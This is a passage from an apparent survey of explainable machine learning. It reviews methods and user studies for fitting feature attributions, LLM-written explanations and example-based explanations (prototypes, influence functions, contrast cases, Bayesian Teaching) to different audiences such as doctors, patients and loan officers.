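A designer can also restrict the model to features the audience understands, so that its explanations don't include obscure ones. Rossberg and colleagues tried this on the telephone data and on medical measurements used to predict whether someone smokes. They picked the ten most informative features, kept the five people had rated most understandable, and trained a model on those five. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most informative features.

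Using the understandable features lowered accuracy very little in this comparison. The figures below show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each of the two possible answers. A random forest combines many decision trees.

| Data and model | Most informative five | Understandable five |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Telephone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
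| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |

Each feature had only about 13 or 14 ratings, and nobody tested the explanations on readers. The follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used the same data with about 30 new ratings per feature. This time, the researchers first cut the list at the point where more features added little information, which left nine for the telephone data and eight for the smoking data. They then kept the five most understandable. For smoking, these were height, age, gender, haemoglobin and weight. The five most informative features included GTP and serum creatinine, two less familiar blood measurements, in place of age and weight.

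Accuracy again hardly changed. On the telephone data, it was 75.25% with the understandable features and 75.35% with the most informative ones. On the smoking data, it was 75.54% and 75.40%. But all of these models used only five features. When the researchers trained random forests on all 24 smoking features, balanced accuracy averaged 83.1%, so using only five seems to have lowered it by nearly eight percentage points with either set. Of the people the full model labelled as smokers, 71% were smokers, compared with 56% for the model with the understandable features. The comparison is rough because the researchers tuned the settings of only the smaller models. On the telephone data, the full model did no better than the small ones. Still, a hospital should compare an understandable model with the best model it could use, not just with another small one.

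The researchers then recruited 126 people to evaluate the explanations, and 59 of them provided usable ratings of single explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable features scored 1.03 points higher on the telephone data and 0.08 points higher on the smoking data, but neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and picked the one they understood better. They had an estimated 64.5% chance of picking the understandable features on the telephone data and about 71.5% on the smoking data, both significantly above 50%.

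The researchers give more weight to the side-by-side choices, because comparisons are more sensitive and nobody has validated the rating scale. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect any difference. But a patient normally sees only one explanation, and the ratings of single explanations suggest that she would barely notice the improvement. Neither test measured whether people understood the explanations correctly.

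This approach changes the model, so it is a form of built-in personalisation and has the same drawback, which is that separate models for doctors and parents could give different predictions for the same child. Its advantage is that the model uses only five features, so an explanation that shows all five has 100% coverage.

### Learning preferences from a ranking

All of these methods need someone to say which features are relevant. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a person to rank a few explanations and infers their preferences from the ranking. The explanations are rules such as "if breathing rate is high and oxygen saturation is low, then the model predicts pneumonia". Many rules may fit a single patient, so the method has to choose which ones to show the doctor.

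The method first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the answers of the model, here a neural network. It then searches the data for rules that predict those answers and keeps the ones that fit the present case. The user ranks some of them, and the method looks for weights that would produce her ranking. It gives each rule a score:

score = (sum of the weights of the features in the rule) + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × length

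Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and get its prediction. Confirmation is the share of cases with that prediction that meet the conditions, minus the share of other cases that meet them. Length is the number of conditions divided by the largest possible number. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

Usually, many sets of weights fit the user's ranking. One version of the method picks the set that leaves the widest gap between neighbouring rules in the ranking. Another draws 10,000 sets that fit and averages them. Both versions then use the weights to rank all the rules for the case, including ones the user never saw, and show her the best.

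Greco and colleagues tested this only on simulated users. They gave each one random weights, had it rank a few rules, and checked whether the method could predict its ranking of the rest. Both versions usually found most of the user's five favourite rules. This is a good test of the algorithm but a rather easy one, because the simulated users chose rules with exactly the kind of formula the method was trying to fit. Real people may choose differently. For example, someone might want to see breathing rate only alongside age, which a sum of separate weights can't express. Users also can't give a feature a negative weight, so the formula can't directly record that they find it misleading.

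Their worked example, about a tumour that the model classifies as benign, also shows that the method can choose the right rules while misjudging why the user prefers them. After the simulated user ranked ten rules, the method correctly identified the user's five favourites, two of which were not among the ten. But it gave no weight to length, which mattered most to this user, and a large weight to confirmation, which hardly mattered. A designer could therefore use the learned weights to choose rules but shouldn't treat them as a description of what a doctor finds relevant. The reported correlation between the predicted and true rankings is 0.41, but the printed rankings differ by only three swaps of neighbouring rules, which gives a correlation of 0.94.

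When two features change together, as breathing rate and oxygen saturation tend to, a rule can match every prediction without naming the feature the model used. This can happen even though Greco and colleagues keep only rules with no exceptions in the data, which they describe as perfect fidelity. Letting users pick their favourite rules makes the problem more likely to matter, because a doctor who likes breathing rate will get a rule about it even if the model uses only oxygen saturation.

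### Turning one set of attributions into several texts

Once the designer has chosen the features, a language model can write the explanation. The main risk is that the text reads well but gets the attributions wrong, so recent systems check it.

PONTE, a system by Vineis and colleagues, describes a reader's preferred style with four numbers from 0 to 1, for technicality, verbosity, depth and actionability (how much information the text includes about what to do next). The numbers start at values for a typical reader, such as a patient or clinician, and change in response to feedback. If a patient says the text is too technical, a language model turns the comment into an adjustment, and the system moves the technicality score by a fifth of that amount.

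The language model receives the SHAP attributions along with a counterfactual, a set of changes to the case that would have led to a different prediction. It must tag each number in its text so that ordinary software can compare the number with the original. Another check looks in the text for every feature that changes in the counterfactual. A language model then scores the style, and if the text fails any check, the system prompts for a rewrite, up to ten times.

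Vineis and colleagues compared this system with writing the text once, without checking it. Between 96% and 99% of the unchecked texts already passed the test for numbers, but fewer were complete. With one language model, 80% of unchecked explanations of diabetes predictions mentioned everything they should, compared with 99% after checking. With another, the share that matched the requested style rose from 39% to 94%. These figures show that the rewriting works, but they come from the same tests that the system rewrote each text to pass.

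The completeness test can also miss the features with the largest attributions, because it covers only those that change in the counterfactual. For example, age may have raised a patient's risk more than any other feature, but no useful counterfactual would require her to be younger. As described, the test would pass a text that never mentioned her age.

The human evidence is limited. Three people gave the system feedback while playing assigned roles, and 17 others rated finished texts, also in roles such as patient or bank officer. The 17 mostly recognised the intended style, but more than half had a background in computer science, so we can't learn much from them about how a worried parent would read the same text.

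The system in Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, writes separate texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists. It starts from a fixed record of the case that contains the prediction, the attributions, the meaning of each feature and a list of claims the text must not make. One language model plans the text for the audience, a second writes it, and a third reviews it. The reviewer checks that the text

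- uses only evidence from the record
- gets the direction and relative size of the attributions right
- describes the model's behaviour rather than a diagnosis or cause
- gives no treatment, prognosis or lifestyle advice
- suits the intended reader.

If the text fails, the reviewer sends it back to the planner, the writer or both, at most twice. In one stroke case, the text listed all the top features as reasons for the model's positive prediction. But hypertension and gender had negative attributions for this patient, so they had pushed the prediction the other way. The reviewer caught the mistake and sent the text back to the writer. A check of the numbers alone could easily miss this kind of error, because a text can get the direction wrong without stating any numbers.

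Like PONTE, this system mostly changes the wording rather than which features the reader sees. The planner can reorder features and adjust the level of detail, and the patient's text omits the raw values, but the texts for all three audiences are based on the same record. A designer who wants a parent and a paediatrician to see different features should therefore choose them before the language model writes the text. The completeness check can then test for those features and the note about what is missing.

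To test whether the texts suited their audiences, Musicco and colleagues had three other language models compare them with the output of simpler systems. The models picked the new system's texts for clinicians and patients, but for data scientists they picked texts from a single prompt that just named the audience. The only human evaluation was a small survey in which five members of each audience rated the new system's texts without seeing the alternatives. Even the patient texts were fairly hard to read, scoring at about the level of the last year of American high school on a standard readability formula. One of the single-prompt systems wrote simpler ones.

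## Choosing which training examples to show

A past case shows the reader all of its features, not just the few a designer would pick for a short list. A doctor looking at an earlier patient sees the age, temperature, blood results and diagnosis, and has to work out which of them matter. There are four common reasons for picking a particular patient, and each implies something different about the prediction.

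| Kind of example | Claim | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | "This case resembles these." | A measure of similarity |
| Prototypes | "This is typical." | A group of cases and a measure of similarity |
| Influential examples | "The prediction depended on these." | The model's parameters and its training data |
| Contrast cases | "This would have been judged otherwise." | The model's predictions for other cases |

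The four rules often pick different patients for the same prediction, so each example needs a label naming the claim it supports.

### Nearest neighbours

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, use a typical measure of similarity. For a past case x and the case to be explained, q (the "query"), it is

similarity(x, q) = (sum of wₐ × simₐ) / (sum of wₐ)

where wₐ is the weight of feature a. For a numerical feature, simₐ is 1 minus the difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. The program shows the past cases with the highest similarity. If patients' ages run from 0 to 90, a 4-year-old and a 13-year-old score 1 − 9/90 = 0.9 on age. The formula treats them as nearly the same age, which no paediatrician would.

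Choosing the training examples most similar to the query doesn't use the model at all, which is the usual reason these examples fail to explain a prediction. Some classifiers predict by a vote among the most similar training examples, so those examples are the basis of the prediction. With any other model, the examples may resemble the query in ways that had no effect on the prediction.

One remedy is to measure similarity using the model's internal values. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes a "twin system" that does this for neural networks. It takes the last intermediate numbers that the network computes for an image and multiplies each by the weight the network gives it for the predicted answer. Two images are then neighbours if similar evidence led the network to that answer. The evidence may still be hard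 to see, since the reader gets two whole images with nothing marking what they have in common.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a case that is typical of a class or group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a rule from Bien and Tibshirani that treats choosing prototypes as a covering problem. Each training case covers every case within a fixed radius. The goal is a small set of prototypes that cover as many cases of their own class, and as few of other classes, as possible.

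Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced a different method, MMD-critic, which compares the whole set of prototypes with the whole dataset. With k as a measure of similarity between two cases, it tries to make this quantity small:

MMD² = (average k among prototypes) − 2 × (average k between prototypes and data) + (average k among data)

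The middle term lowers MMD² when prototypes are close to the data, and the first term raises it when prototypes are close to each other. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains the search, which starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds whichever case lowers MMD² the most.

Suppose 100 past loan applicants failed to repay, of whom 80 were salaried and 20 self-employed. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two applicants in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average k among the data is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With one salaried prototype, MMD² is 1 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.68 = 0.08. Adding another salaried applicant leaves it at 0.08, but adding a self-employed one raises it to 0.18. If the bank shows only two prototypes, both will be salaried and the self-employed fifth of the group will not be represented, because a self-employed applicant is chosen only as the third prototype.

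This is why Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough. Their method also selects criticisms, which are cases from parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly. A self-employed applicant would be a useful criticism here. In their small pilot study, the prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data.

MMD-critic analyses only the distribution of the data, not the model, so *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) classes it as a method that comes "before the model". Its prototypes show what a typical case looks like, which may differ from what the model learned. To explain the model, a designer can group cases by the model's predictions instead of their recorded answers, and measure similarity using the model's internal representations.

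Several newer methods build on MMD-critic. ProtoDash weights each prototype by its importance. For random forests, A-PETE uses the trees to measure similarity and sets the number of prototypes to show. *TraNCE* (2025) uses MMD-critic to find training images that illustrate the concepts an image-recognition network has learned.

Another approach is to build the prototypes into the model. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, scores how similar parts of a new image are to prototypes it learned in training, and uses those scores directly to make its prediction. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026) adapts the idea to tabular medical data. Because the model uses these prototypes to make its predictions, they can't misdescribe it in the way MMD-critic's can, but the hospital has to replace its model to get them. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026)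 argues that prototypes remain neglected for tabular data, where people mostly rely on methods such as SHAP and LIME.

### Influential examples

The most direct way to find influential examples is to delete one past patient, train the model again and see how far the prediction moves. With thousands of patients, this means training the model thousands of times. Koh and Liang, whose 2017 work Schneider and Handali cite as an example-based method, used influence functions to estimate the effect without retraining:

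influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about a case. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss for training example z changes as each model parameter changes, and ∇L(q) does the same for the query. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current parameters. The result estimates how much the query's loss would change if z counted slightly more in training. Reversing its sign and dividing by the number of training examples gives an estimate of the effect of deleting z. The correct answer for a new patient is usually unknown, so the program calculates her loss from the model's own answer.

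The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that one example makes only a small difference. Large neural networks often violate the first assumption, and their H is too big to calculate exactly. A later method, TracIn, avoids H by using copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, it estimates how much a training step on z would have changed the loss for q, and it adds up the results. A hospital that bought its model may not have those copies.

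When an explanation shows the training examples that most influenced a prediction, the usual problem is that the same odd cases keep turning up. In a diagnostic model, mislabelled and ambiguous patients have a large effect on the boundary between diagnoses, so they can appear as explanations for almost any patient. This is useful to an engineer, who can correct the labels, but a doctor who asks about a child with a cough and is shown an adult with the wrong recorded diagnosis may reasonably conclude that the software is broken.

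The claim "the prediction depended on these" can also be too strong. If deleting the most influential patient from the training data would lower the predicted probability only from 0.82 to 0.81, the prediction hardly depended on her. An explanation is better if it also shows the size of the change.

### Contrast cases

The simplest contrast case is the most similar past case with a different answer, which Cummins and Bridge call the nearest miss. To explain a model, "answer" should mean the model's prediction for that case. If the program uses the recorded diagnosis instead, it may pick a past patient for whom the model predicts the same diagnosis as for the current patient, and it would be false to claim that the model's predictions for the two differ.

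The nearest miss can also lie on the same side of the class boundary as the query. Suppose the three most similar past cases vote on the prediction, and two outvote the third. The outvoted case may be the nearest miss, but it could be an isolated exception among cases of the predicted class. To make it more likely that the contrast case lies across the boundary, Cummins and Bridge find the most similar past case of the predicted class and require the contrast case to be further from it than the query is.

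A bigger difficulty is that real people differ in many ways at once. If a bank refuses an applicant and shows him someone it accepted, that person may have a higher income, smaller debts and no missed payments, so he can't tell which difference mattered. A program could invent an applicant who differs only in income, but that applicant wouldn't be a training example and might not be a plausible person. People may not want the smallest possible difference anyway. Ford and Keane cite *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, which found that people asked to explain misclassified images often changed them more than necessary, bringing them closer to a typical member of the class.

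### Why a less similar case can be more convincing

A model's decision boundary separates cases that get one answer from cases that get another. A past case that lies between the query and this boundary can be more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Cummins and Bridge give the example of a woman whose friend says she has drunk too much to drive. She might accept this if a similar person who drank the same amount was over the limit. It would be even harder for her to disagree if that person drank less than she did and was still over the limit. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* describes this as an a fortiori argument, meaning that if the conclusion holds in a less clear-cut case, it should hold in this one too.

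Doyle and colleagues developed the original method, explanation-oriented retrieval, for case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding similar old ones. The method gives a score of 0 to past cases whose answer differs from the query's. Each remaining case gets a weighted average of its feature scores, which the program reads off curves that experts have approved. If the query is a person over the limit, the alcohol curve gives high scores to people who drank less than she did and low scores to people who drank more. The high scores fall gently as the gap grows. Cummins and Bridge report that an expert preferred the cases this method chose to the nearest neighbours in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

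The drawback is that someone has to draw a curve for every feature and every possible answer. Cummins and Bridge wanted a method that used only ordinary similarity. Their program finds a contrast case on the other side of the boundary, looks for past cases with the query's answer that lie between the query and the contrast case, and shows the one most similar to the contrast case. The simplest version skips the "between" test and shows the case with the query's answer that is most similar to the contrast case.

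They tried this on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs, including each person's weight, last meal, units of alcohol drunk and breathalyser reading. Thirty staff and students from their department then saw pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing one. The simplest version beat the hand-drawn curves by 27 votes to 2, with one person undecided. More than half of the 30 had already heard about the idea, but the others voted much the same way.

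Every method in the pub experiment was designed to find cases near the boundary, and the researchers left out any explanation that fell back on the nearest neighbour. The evidence for preferring boundary cases to neighbours therefore comes from only one expert and nine comparisons. The researchers also showed only correct predictions, because they wanted to convince people of the answer. Neither test checked whether boundary cases are also more convincing when the model is wrong, in which case they could do harm.

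Mislabelled records tend to end up near the boundary, so a rule that picks the case closest to it will often pick errors. Cummins and Bridge suggest choosing the eligible case nearest the query instead, or one about halfway through the range. The argument also depends on knowing whether increasing each feature makes the answer more or less likely. More alcohol always makes someone more likely to be over the limit, but a very high or very low temperature can be a bad sign in a baby.

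Doyle and colleagues built a system that used their method to advise on bronchiolitis, a chest infection in young children. *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool* (Walsh, Doyle and colleagues, 2008) includes a sample of its output. The system recommends admitting a baby to hospital and cites an earlier child who was older and responded better to treatment but still needed admission. The accompanying text also includes facts that weaken the argument for admission. For example, the earlier child had moderate drawing-in of the skin around the ribs before treatment, and the new patient had none. The text also mentions the new patient's lower heart rate after treatment, although the table lists 129 for both children.

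Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, found that explanations of this kind made the system more useful to practitioners. Walsh and colleagues then checked whether different doctors found the same cases useful. For 109 children, they compared ratings from the emergency staff who had treated the child with ratings from two paediatric emergency physicians who had published research on bronchiolitis. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for the usefulness of the past case was 0.36 between the treating staff and one specialist, −0.02 between the treating staff and the other specialist, and −0.01 between the two specialists. The specialists agreed much better about the recommendation itself, with a kappa of 0.56.

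Even two specialists in the same illness may not want to see the same past patient as an example. The specialists judged from records rather than seeing the children, which probably lowered their agreement with the treating staff but doesn't explain why they disagreed with each other.

### Three ways to fit examples to an audience

A designer can start with any of the four kinds of example and then adjust the choice to suit the reader. The crudest adjustment is a hard filter, which removes every past case outside the audience's experience and applies the usual rule to the rest. For Schneider and Handali's paediatrician, who sees only children, the filter would remove adult cases.

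A filter guarantees that every case shown is familiar and keeps the remaining cases in the same order. But it leaves out every unfamiliar case, however similar or influential. If the hospital has only a few records of children with a rare disease, the most similar child may be nothing like the patient. The label also has to change from "the most similar patients" to "the most similar children", or from "the patients who most influenced this prediction" to "the children who most influenced this prediction".

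A softer approach adds a penalty to the distance. As an illustration,

score = distance(x, q) + λ × mismatch(x)

where mismatch is 0 for a familiar kind of case and 1 for an unfamiliar one, and the program shows the cases with the lowest scores. Suppose a loan officer handles only self-employed applicants, and λ is 0.2. A salaried applicant at a distance of 0.10 scores 0.30. He loses to a self-employed applicant at 0.25 but beats one at 0.35. An unfamiliar case can therefore still appear if it is more than λ closer than the familiar ones.

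The penalty still allows strong evidence to be shown, but the ranking no longer measures similarity alone, and the data don't determine the right value of λ. A designer could ask the audience. For the bronchiolitis system, experts wanted a graded penalty on age differences, with a past case's score falling sharply as the child's age moved away from the patient's. They probably wanted this for medical reasons as much as for familiarity, since a few months make a large difference in a baby.

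Karolczak and Stefanowski, in *This part looks alike this*, also add a term to the distance, but to reflect the model rather than the audience. The term measures how far the same features are important for a case and for its prototype. They report that this match tended to improve as they gave the term more weight. However, the printed formula adds the match to a total that the program minimises, which should favour prototypes that share fewer important features with the case. Anyone who borrows the formula should check the sign, because the wrong one would make a penalty meant to avoid showing adult cases to a paediatrician favour those cases instead.

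The remaining approach follows Schneider and Handali's suggestion of choosing cases that best cover the features the audience uses. They give no formula, but one could write

value of a set = sum over features of (use weight × best illustration in the set)

The use weight is a relevance weight that measures how much the audience relies on a feature. "Best illustration" measures, from 0 to 1, how clearly the feature is shown at work in the case from the set that shows it best. One way to compute it is to divide the feature's attribution in that case by its largest attribution across all cases.

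Suppose the loan officer's weights are 0.9 for debts, 0.8 for missed payments and 0.3 for income. Applicant A illustrates only debts, with a score of 1.0. Applicant B illustrates debts at 0.6 and missed payments at 0.7, and applicant C illustrates only income, at 1.0. A program that adds one case at a time starts with B, whose value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.10. Next, A would add 0.36 by raising the score for debts from 0.6 to 1.0, while C would add 0.30, so the officer sees B and A.

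This gives the officer cases she can reason about in her own terms. But the formula doesn't take the query into account, so the chosen applicants may not resemble the one she asked about. The designer can fix this by choosing only from, say, the 50 most similar applicants. A harder problem to fix, which weighted feature lists share, is that the formula gives no weight to features she never uses, even if the model relies on them heavily.

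Of the three, the penalty seems the best default for nearest neighbours, because it allows an unfamiliar case to be shown when the familiar ones are poor matches. For influential examples, it is better to leave the ranking alone and explain the unfamiliar cases, because adjusting the ranking for the audience would obscure which examples had the most influence.

### Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

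Ford and Keane designed a method for people who know nothing about the subject. They tested it with native English speakers on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Someone who can't read Kannada can't tell whether a shape is a 4, so they have to judge the model's answer from the examples alone.

The method selects regions and builds a prototype for each digit in advance. It uses LIME to find the regions that matter most in a sample of 1,000 training images of the digit, and keeps those that recur. It then blanks out each region to see how much the model's confidence changes, discards the unimportant ones, and removes near-duplicates until at most seven remain. To build the prototype, it takes the median of every pixel across all training images of that digit, so the result is a composite rather than a real training example.

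When the model labels a new image, the program compares the training images of the predicted digit with the prototype:

loss = ρ × sum over regions of ‖M × (N − P)‖²

N is a training image, P is the prototype, and M is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest. The constant ρ was 1. The three images with the lowest loss become the explanation.

This formula does not use the new image, so if the program ranks all the training images of the predicted digit, as Ford and Keane describe, it will show the same three for every image that gets that label. Despite the name, these examples are closer to prototypes than to neighbours, and an accurate label would be "this is what the model's answer usually looks like".

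Measurements on 100 test images fit this description. On average, the selected examples were further from the new image than ordinary nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second difference is expected because the method selects examples for their closeness to the prototype.

The user study had 98 participants. Each saw 36 images, shown with the model's label and three examples. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw neighbours from the twin system as examples, and the other saw examples from the new method.

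| Measure | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the model | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |

People shown the feature-guided examples were better at spotting errors, without becoming more suspicious of correct labels, and were about 18% faster. This is probably because, when the model mistakes one digit for another, the nearest neighbours are often unusual examples that happen to look like the new image, so the wrong label seems plausible. Typical examples make the mismatch obvious. Boundary cases serve the opposite purpose. A designer who wants readers to catch mistakes should probably show typical cases of the predicted answer and be wary of cases picked because they are convincing.

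The improvement was modest, and participants did not notice it. Their ratings of how helpful the explanations were, how much they trusted the system and how satisfied they were did not differ significantly between groups. All the images were clean, centred digits, and Ford and Keane chose the six digits that the model confused most. No group saw only the median image or ordinary prototypes, so the study doesn't show whether the elaborate search for important regions was needed.

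The method also collects no information about the reader, so it treats all non-experts alike. Ford and Keane leave adaptive selection of features to future work. Bayesian Teaching and I-CEE, by contrast, choose examples by predicting what a person will learn from them.

### Highlighting what the cases have in common

Once the examples are chosen, the reader still has to find the relevant part of each. Cummins and Bridge noticed that an expert struggled to judge past cases with 14 features. They suggest highlighting the important features or leaving out the rest. Highlighting seems safer because, as they warn, users may suspect the system of hiding something if features disappear.

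For tabular data, Karolczak and Stefanowski highlight what they call "alike parts" of the query and its nearest prototype. They compute SHAP attributions for both cases, square them, and divide each square by the total for its case. They then multiply the two results for each feature and highlight the features whose product is above average. In an example about apple quality, the method selected size, sweetness and ripeness from seven features.

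Squaring removes the sign, so a feature can count as similar even if it raised the prediction for the query and lowered it for the prototype. A designer should check the direction of each feature's effect before telling a reader that both cases got their answer for the same reason. According to the abstract, the method improves users' comprehension, but the experiments involved no users. A later paper, *Alike Parts* (2026), notes that surprisingly few studies have looked at how best to present prototypes to people.

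*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, by Kenny, Delaney and Keane, reports a user study on explanations for images. Their program finds the region of a new image that most affected the network's answer. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the region that the network represents most similarly, ignoring regions that had little effect on the network's answer. The reader sees a box around each of the two regions.

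In the study, 163 people rated how correct the labels on 24 misclassified everyday images were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw half of the images with boxes and half without. Boxes made no difference for clearly wrong labels (1.37 with and 1.38 without), but they raised the rating for ambiguous images in one of the two sets from 2.83 to 3.04. In one ambiguous image, a box around the lemon on a lemon-decorated pie helped people see why the network had labelled the image "lemon".

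Kenny and colleagues consider this appropriate, because "lemon" is a defensible label for that picture. The evidence is thin, though, because they separated the ambiguous images from the others after seeing the ratings, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036). The result also means that highlighting made some officially wrong answers look less wrong. That is harmless when the picture shows a pie, but the same effect could mislead a doctor if a box highlighted a real resemblance between two scans that is unrelated to the disease.

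## Choosing examples with a model of how the audience learns

The usual rules for picking nearest neighbours and prototypes don't predict what a reader will conclude from those examples. A designer can try to predict this with a learner model, a program that takes in an explanation and returns what a reader would probably believe after seeing it. The designer can test thousands of explanations on the learner model and show people only the one that worked best.

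*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) shows how few examples a learner needs if the teacher knows how she learns. Suppose a model flags every child whose temperature is above some cutoff, and a nurse wants to know the cutoff. If she sees n children at random, her error is roughly proportional to 1/n. If she can choose which temperatures to ask about, she can halve her uncertainty with each answer. A teacher who knows that the cutoff is 38.0°C needs to show her only two children, one at 37.9°C whom the model didn't flag and one at 38.1°C whom it did.

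The best pair depends on the learner. Zhu also considers a learner who struggles to tell similar items apart, and gives each pair of examples a penalty of c divided by the gap between them. The best gap is then c. A parent whose thermometer shows only whole degrees would learn more from children at 37 and 39 than from the nurse's pair.

### Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching applies this idea to explanations of models. In the general form given by Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the probability of choosing explanation x to convey a target belief T is

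P(x | T) = L(T | x) × P(x) / (sum of L(T | x′) × P(x′) over all candidates x′)

L(T | x), the learner model's output, is the probability that a reader would give to T after seeing x. P(x) is a weight the designer gives each explanation in advance, for example to favour short ones. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The target belief might be "the model labels this X-ray as pneumonia" or "the model relies mostly on breathing rate". The formula doesn't require the target belief to be true, so the designer has to make sure it is.

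Most methods show the explanation with the highest probability. Yang and colleagues warn that this can produce consistently poor explanations when the learner model is somewhat wrong about people. They suggest drawing explanations at random in proportion to their probabilities, which can work better on average. Sampling this way also lets the designer check whether explanations with higher probabilities teach people more.

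### Colour, shape or size

Here is an invented example. A model sorts blocks into groups A and B by shape alone, with cubes in A and balls in B. Readers have seen it put a small red cube in A and a large blue ball in B, so they can't yet tell whether it uses colour, shape or size. Two audiences start with different beliefs about this:

| Rule | Audience 1 | Audience 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.2 |
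| Shape | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Size | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose the designer can show one more block. A large red ball in B rules out colour, because a model that used colour would have put it in A with the red cube. It doesn't distinguish between shape and size. The learner model sets colour to 0 and rescales the other two beliefs, so the belief in shape becomes

- audience 1: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5
- audience 2: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25

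A small blue ball in B rules out size instead, which gives 0.25 for audience 1 and 0.5 for audience 2. If the two balls are the only candidates and have equal weights, Bayesian Teaching picks the red ball for audience 1 with probability 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, and the blue ball for audience 2 with the same probability.

The weights P(x) can reverse this choice. If the designer gives the blue ball a weight of 0.75 and the red ball 0.25, perhaps because blue balls are more familiar, the products for audience 1 are 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 for the blue ball and 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.13 for the red ball. The blue ball becomes the more likely choice, although audience 1 would learn less from it than from the red ball.

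The example needs to fit the audience here only because each ball leaves one wrong rule possible. A small red ball in B would rule out both colour and size, raising everyone's belief in shape to 1. Showing both of the other balls would do the same. A designer should therefore look for examples that work for every audience before building separate learner models. Real data may not contain such examples, because patients who differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

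The calculation also assumes that readers consider all three rules and reason strictly. If a reader had already ruled out shape, the red ball would leave her certain that the model uses size.

### Tests on photographs and X-rays

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on 631 people. Each person saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a "robot" had given each photograph. The robot was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and it had mislabeled 100 of the photographs. People got no feedback on their guesses.

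There were 15 groups. Some saw only the photograph, while others also saw four training images (two for each label), saliency maps or both. Some groups saw the real names of the labels and others saw "Category A" and "Category B".

To choose the four images, the program could search about a million combinations per photograph. The learner model was almost the same network as the robot. It measured how well the photograph fitted each pair of images and computed

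L = (fit to the pair for the robot's label) / (fit to that pair + fit to the other pair)

A set of images counted as helpful if L was above 0.8. The table compares people who saw helpful examples and saliency maps with people who saw no explanation. Both groups had real label names.

| Correct guesses about the robot | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.83% | 55.04% |
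| Robot was right | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Robot was wrong | 32.54% | 43.98% |

Without an explanation, people did no better than chance because they mostly expected the robot to see what they saw. The researchers call this belief projection. Explanations made people more likely to expect a mistake, which helped when the robot was wrong but hurt when it was right.

The overall gain therefore depends on the robot being wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Explanations raised the accuracy of people's guesses by 11.4 percentage points when the robot was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 when the robot was right. At these rates, they would make guesses worse overall for any model that is wrong less than about 36% of the time. A hospital would be unlikely to use a model that was wrong more often than that, but explanations could still be worthwhile there because missing an error can do far more harm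 than doubting a correct answer.

The chosen examples also account for less of the benefit than the overall result suggests. Across all groups, saliency maps helped people predict the robot's mistakes, while seeing examples made no significant difference. Helpful examples did better than "random" ones when the robot was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08). The researchers also picked the "random" examples to spread L evenly between 0 and 1, instead of drawing them at random, so many of them pointed the learner model to the wrong label. The comparison shows that bad examples can mislead people, but it probably exaggerates how much a designer would gain by choosing helpful examples over picking training images at random.

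The experiment used the same learner model for everyone, so it can't show whether using different models for different audiences would help. But it does give some guidance on who needs examples. Examples were most useful when the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier, and the robot was right. People who can't tell the breeds apart need to see examples of each, while people who know them well can use a saliency map to notice that the robot focused on the wrong part of the image.

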